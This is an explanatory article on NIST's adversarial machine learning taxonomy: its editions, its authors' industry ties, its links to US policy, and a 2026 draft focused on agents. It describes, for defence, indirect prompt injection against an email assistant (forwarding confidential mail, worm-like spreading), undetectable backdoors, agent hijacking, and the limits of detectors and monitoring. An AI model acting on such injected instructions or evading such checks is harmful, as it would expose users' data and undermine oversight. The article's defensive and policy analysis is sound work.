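Cisco has a similar interest in provenance. In 2026 it launched a public catalogue detailing the origins, licences and security of almost 900 models. Fordyce did not co-write the announcement, but her advice to consider provenance tools suits her employer.

It also made sense to include people from a security company. SEI had found too little in the 2019 draft about systems in use, and a security company sees how its customers deploy models and which flaws cause them trouble. NIST also meant the report for people who govern AI systems as well as those who build them, and a policy specialist could help make it useful to those who govern them. Whether Fordyce did this is not documented.

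Vassilev and colleagues are frank about the failures of existing defences, and the final report does not read like an advertisement, though such warnings can also increase demand for monitoring products. Two of the four authors had no stated tie to Robust Intelligence, and NIST's editorial review board approved the text. Outside scrutiny was weaker because the half on generative AI had no public draft. That half covers prompt injection, for which the company was promoting detection tools.

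## The report in US policy and its later editions

NIST links the report to its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). The final version came out about nine weeks after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, while NIST was working on several tasks from the order, but there is no documented connection between the report and the order.

### Using the taxonomy with the AI RMF

NIST wrote in its notice of the final report that the work "can help put NIST's AI Risk Management Framework into practice", but did not explain how. The framework has seven attributes of trustworthy AI, which Vassilev showed in a 2025 presentation: valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair. The taxonomy is most useful for security and privacy. A hypothetical case shows how it could fit into the framework's four functions: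 govern, map, measure and manage. A company wants to give its staff an assistant that reads their email and can send replies.

Under the govern function, the company decides which mailboxes the assistant may read, who approves new features and who can switch it off. Such rules also matter for threats that tests may miss, such as the mathematically undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues described. Vassilev and colleagues wrote in E2023 that if these backdoors prove practical, the only protection may be to control access to the model and vet outside components. They refer readers to the AI RMF for more.

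To map the risks, the company's analysts list the ways an outsider's text can reach the model. Anyone who emails an employee can put text in front of the assistant, a capability the taxonomy calls resource control. The attack is indirect prompt injection, and its objective could be to make the assistant forward confidential mail to the attacker. E2025 also describes a message that instructs the assistant to send similar messages to everyone in the user's contact list, so that the attack spreads like a worm.

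The company can measure the risk by planting hostile messages in a test mailbox. E2025 lists a public tool for such tests, AgentDojo, which measures how vulnerable AI agents are to instructions hidden in the data they retrieve. If 6 of 200 planted messages succeed, the success rate is 3%. A real attack could succeed much more often, because an attacker who learns which messages work will send only those.

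The company then has to manage the risk. It could require an employee to approve every outgoing message, let one model read untrusted mail and allow only a different model to act, or not deploy the assistant.

Vassilev and colleagues do not match attacks to the framework's functions in this way. They write in E2025 that the taxonomy "deliberately leaves aside" how organisations should make decisions in light of the attacks. For those decisions, they point to risk profiles, which adapt the AI RMF to a type of system. In E2023 they wrote that a profile by Barrett and colleagues "should be used" for potentially catastrophic risks from generative AI. In E2025 they added NIST's own generative AI profile, but wrote only that such profiles "may assist" developers and users. In E2023 they also called for guidelines to complement the AI RMF where privacy is especially important.

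E2025 gives a little more guidance on conflicting aims. Suppose version A of a system is 92% accurate and resists 60% of test attacks, while version B is 90% accurate and resists 50%. A company can discard B, which is worse than A on both measures. If version C is 88% accurate and resists 75%, neither A nor C is better overall, and the company has to decide which measure matters more. A and C are called Pareto-optimal because improving either one on one measure would make it worse on the other. Vassilev and colleagues recommend comparing defences this way, although it makes testing more expensive.

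### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, more than seven months after NIST published the draft taxonomy. In section 4.1, printed in the Federal Register (2023), he gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, 270 days to:

- develop a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI;
- develop a companion to NIST's Secure Software Development Framework for generative AI and "dual-use foundation models";
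- launch an initiative on guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities, especially those that could cause harm in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity;
- establish guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws;
- help make testing environments available, together with the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation.

Dual-use foundation models are, roughly, general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons.

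The 270 days ended on 26 July 2024. That day NIST released final reports on generative AI, secure software and AI standards, and a first public draft on managing the misuse of dual-use foundation models, according to its page on the order, *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The law firm King & Spalding's *NIST releases series of AI guidelines* also lists a software package that measures how adversarial attacks affect an AI system's performance. The software deals with the same subject as AI 100-2 but is a separate product.

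The generative AI companion that the order called for is NIST's risk profile. It is also easy to confuse with the taxonomy, since both accompany the AI RMF and cover generative AI. NIST does not list AI 100-2 among its responses to the order, and its notice of the final report mentions the AI RMF but not the order. By contrast, NIST published a draft on evaluating differential privacy on 11 December 2023, less than four weeks before the final taxonomy, and announced it as progress on one of the order's tasks.

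E2023 does not mention the order in its executive summary or in its discussion of remaining challenges. That discussion includes the report's most political question, whether powerful open models should be allowed. There is no evidence that the order encouraged NIST to finish the report quickly, though it may have.

The order gave some of NIST's other guidance legal weight. Under section 4.2, companies developing dual-use foundation models had to send the government the results of red-team tests based on NIST's guidelines. Until the Secretary of Commerce set other criteria, this requirement applied mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies could have used the taxonomy to name the attacks in their reports, but the order did not require it.

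President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In a later order, reproduced by the legal site Counsel Stack, he told advisers to identify actions taken under Biden's order that might conflict with the new policy, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind them as appropriate. AI 100-2 was not such an action, and as voluntary guidance it had no legal force. Some documents that NIST had written in response to Biden's order also remained in use. In March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues still referred readers to NIST's generative AI profile and its draft on misuse.

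### E2025

NIST published E2025 on 24 March 2025. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute and Maia Hamin of the US AI Safety Institute joined the four earlier authors, and all six stated they had contributed equally. Fordyce and Anderson now represented Cisco. NIST announced that it had "finalized the guidelines", although E2023 was also a final version.

The new edition's index lists attacks with identifiers, such as NISTAML.015 for indirect prompt injection and NISTAML.023 for the backdoor in the road-sign case. The identifiers belong to five groups: availability, integrity, privacy, misuse and supply chain. The groups overlap because the first four are objectives of the attacker, while a supply chain is a route for an attack.

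As a result, some identifiers are more informative than others. Model poisoning has three, one each for availability, integrity and supply-chain attacks. Indirect prompt injection has the same identifier, NISTAML.015, whether the attacker wants to disable a system, corrupt its answers or steal data, so an incident report that gives only the identifier leaves out the attacker's objective. The index also omits NISTAML.016 and NISTAML.017, two identifiers in the main text that concern attacks on availability. In June 2025 NIST noted an error on the index's first page and planned to correct it in a later version.

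E2025 replaces "abuse violation" with "misuse violation" and narrows the category. In E2023, abuse could result from direct or indirect prompt injection, but the E2025 index lists only direct prompt injection under misuse. If hidden text on a web page makes an assistant recommend a fraudulent product, Vassilev and colleagues now classify this as an integrity attack, because a third party has turned the system against its user. The change also settles how to classify a deliberately wrong summary, which E2025 lists only under integrity.

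A new section, about half a page long, covers agents. An agent is a program that prompts a model repeatedly, acts on the model's output, for example by running a search or some code, and includes the results in the next prompt. Agents are vulnerable to many of the same attacks as chatbots, but the consequences can be worse because agents can take actions. An attacker who hijacks one may be able to run arbitrary code or copy data from the computer it works on. Vassilev and colleagues say research on agent security is still in its early stages.

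The advice on defences also changed. In E2023, Vassilev and colleagues mostly described ways to make a model resist prompt injection or to filter its inputs and outputs. In E2025, they report that current models remain "highly vulnerable" to direct prompt injection, and add advice for designers who assume that such attacks will sometimes succeed. For example, a designer might deny a model that reads untrusted text access to sensitive data. This makes the model less useful, but the protection does not depend on the model recognising an attack. In an interview for Nextgov's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025), Vassilev said, "All models are vulnerable in all stages of their development, deployment, and use".

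Vassilev and colleagues removed the section on open and closed models without explaining why. They also added a section on risk management, which contains some of the most useful material for policy. In it, for example, they warn that organisations may need more than adversarial testing before they trust a model in high-stakes settings.

### Cisco's criticism

In December 2025 Cisco published its own AI security framework, which criticizes existing taxonomies, including NIST's, for covering only part of the field. The criticism is true of AI 100-2. E2025 repeats that its terms are not exhaustive and that accidental failures are out of scope. It adds that work on adversarial machine learning does not completely solve AI safety or security, and is not merely a part of either.

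The criticism matters most to an organisation that uses the taxonomy as a checklist. Its staff could check every entry in the index and still miss an assistant that gives dangerous advice by accident, or a server whose password has been stolen. They would need other guidance for those risks. Cisco was also right if it meant agents, since half a page was not much space for systems that can send messages and run code.

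Replacing a narrow taxonomy with a broad one has a drawback, however, because each new framework adds another set of terms to translate. Cisco also sells AI security products and so benefits from a broad view of the risks. It had employed two of E2025's six authors, so it was not a complete outsider when it made the criticism. Others in the industry were more positive. When E2023 came out, Joseph Thacker, an AI engineer at the security company AppOmni, told SecurityWeek that it was the best AI security publication he had seen, and praised its depth and coverage.

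### NIST's proof of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning to AI. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. NIST concluded that its proof supports moving to a security model in which organisations continuously monitor and update their AI systems.

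This gives more reason for pessimism about defences than E2023 did. Vassilev and colleagues had blamed the weakness of defences on a current lack of secure algorithms, which left open the possibility that better ones would solve the problem. But Gödel's theorem describes a limit that remains however many rules one adds. If the same holds for AI security, no fixed set of defences will be enough, and organisations will have to keep looking for new attacks after release.

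E2025 already contained results pointing to the same conclusion. One is that no model-based detector can prevent all forbidden outputs. Another is that if a model has any probability, however small, of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt exists that triggers the behaviour. Safety training that makes the behaviour rarer without eliminating it therefore leaves the model open to attack.

Despite this general limit, defences can still offer narrower guarantees, such as a proof that small changes to a given image cannot alter a classifier's answer. Vassilev and colleagues also argue that testing before release is worthwhile because it can block many routes of attack and make an attack too difficult for most attackers.

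Tramèr's result on detecting altered inputs means that even a company that monitors its system constantly will still miss some attacks. It can reduce the damage by limiting what the system can do and by fixing flaws quickly once it finds them. The company with the email assistant would keep measuring and managing the risk for as long as it used the assistant.

### The draft of November 2026

When E2025 came out, NIST planned to update the report every year. The next edition appeared more than 19 months later, on 9 November 2026, as an initial public draft. It is numbered NIST SP 2400-102 E2026 instead of AI 100-2. Comments are due by 18 December, which gives reviewers less than six weeks, far less time than they had for the 2023 draft. They can comment on the new material before NIST makes it final, which was not the case for the generative AI half of E2023.

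The draft focuses on attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, as NIST (2026) explained in a bulletin that day. It now has a separate index for attacks on agents as well as the general one. This partly fills the largest gap in E2025.

NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI". On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, that told federal agencies to change the term. According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?* (2026), the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. NIST's topic page on AI, first published in 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence*.

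Despite the new term, the draft covers the same kind of system as E2025. NIST's summary of the draft is identical to the abstract of E2025 except for the document's series name and the change from "AI" to "SI". But as Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, "superintelligence" typically means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities when used outside the government. This is a disadvantage for a document meant to establish a common language, because a reader who knows only that meaning could think the draft is about future machines rather than the agents that companies already use.

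NIST's web page for the draft lists five authors, Vassilev, Oprea, Fordyce, Davies and Hamin. The page's metadata, which citation software often reads, names only Hamin, so automatically generated citations may omit the others. Fordyce is now affiliated with ElevenLabs, which makes AI-generated voices. She was at Robust Intelligence and then Cisco for the two previous versions, which suggests that her role did not depend on representing a particular employer. Because Anderson is no longer an author and Fordyce has changed companies, the draft has no author from a company that sells AI security products.
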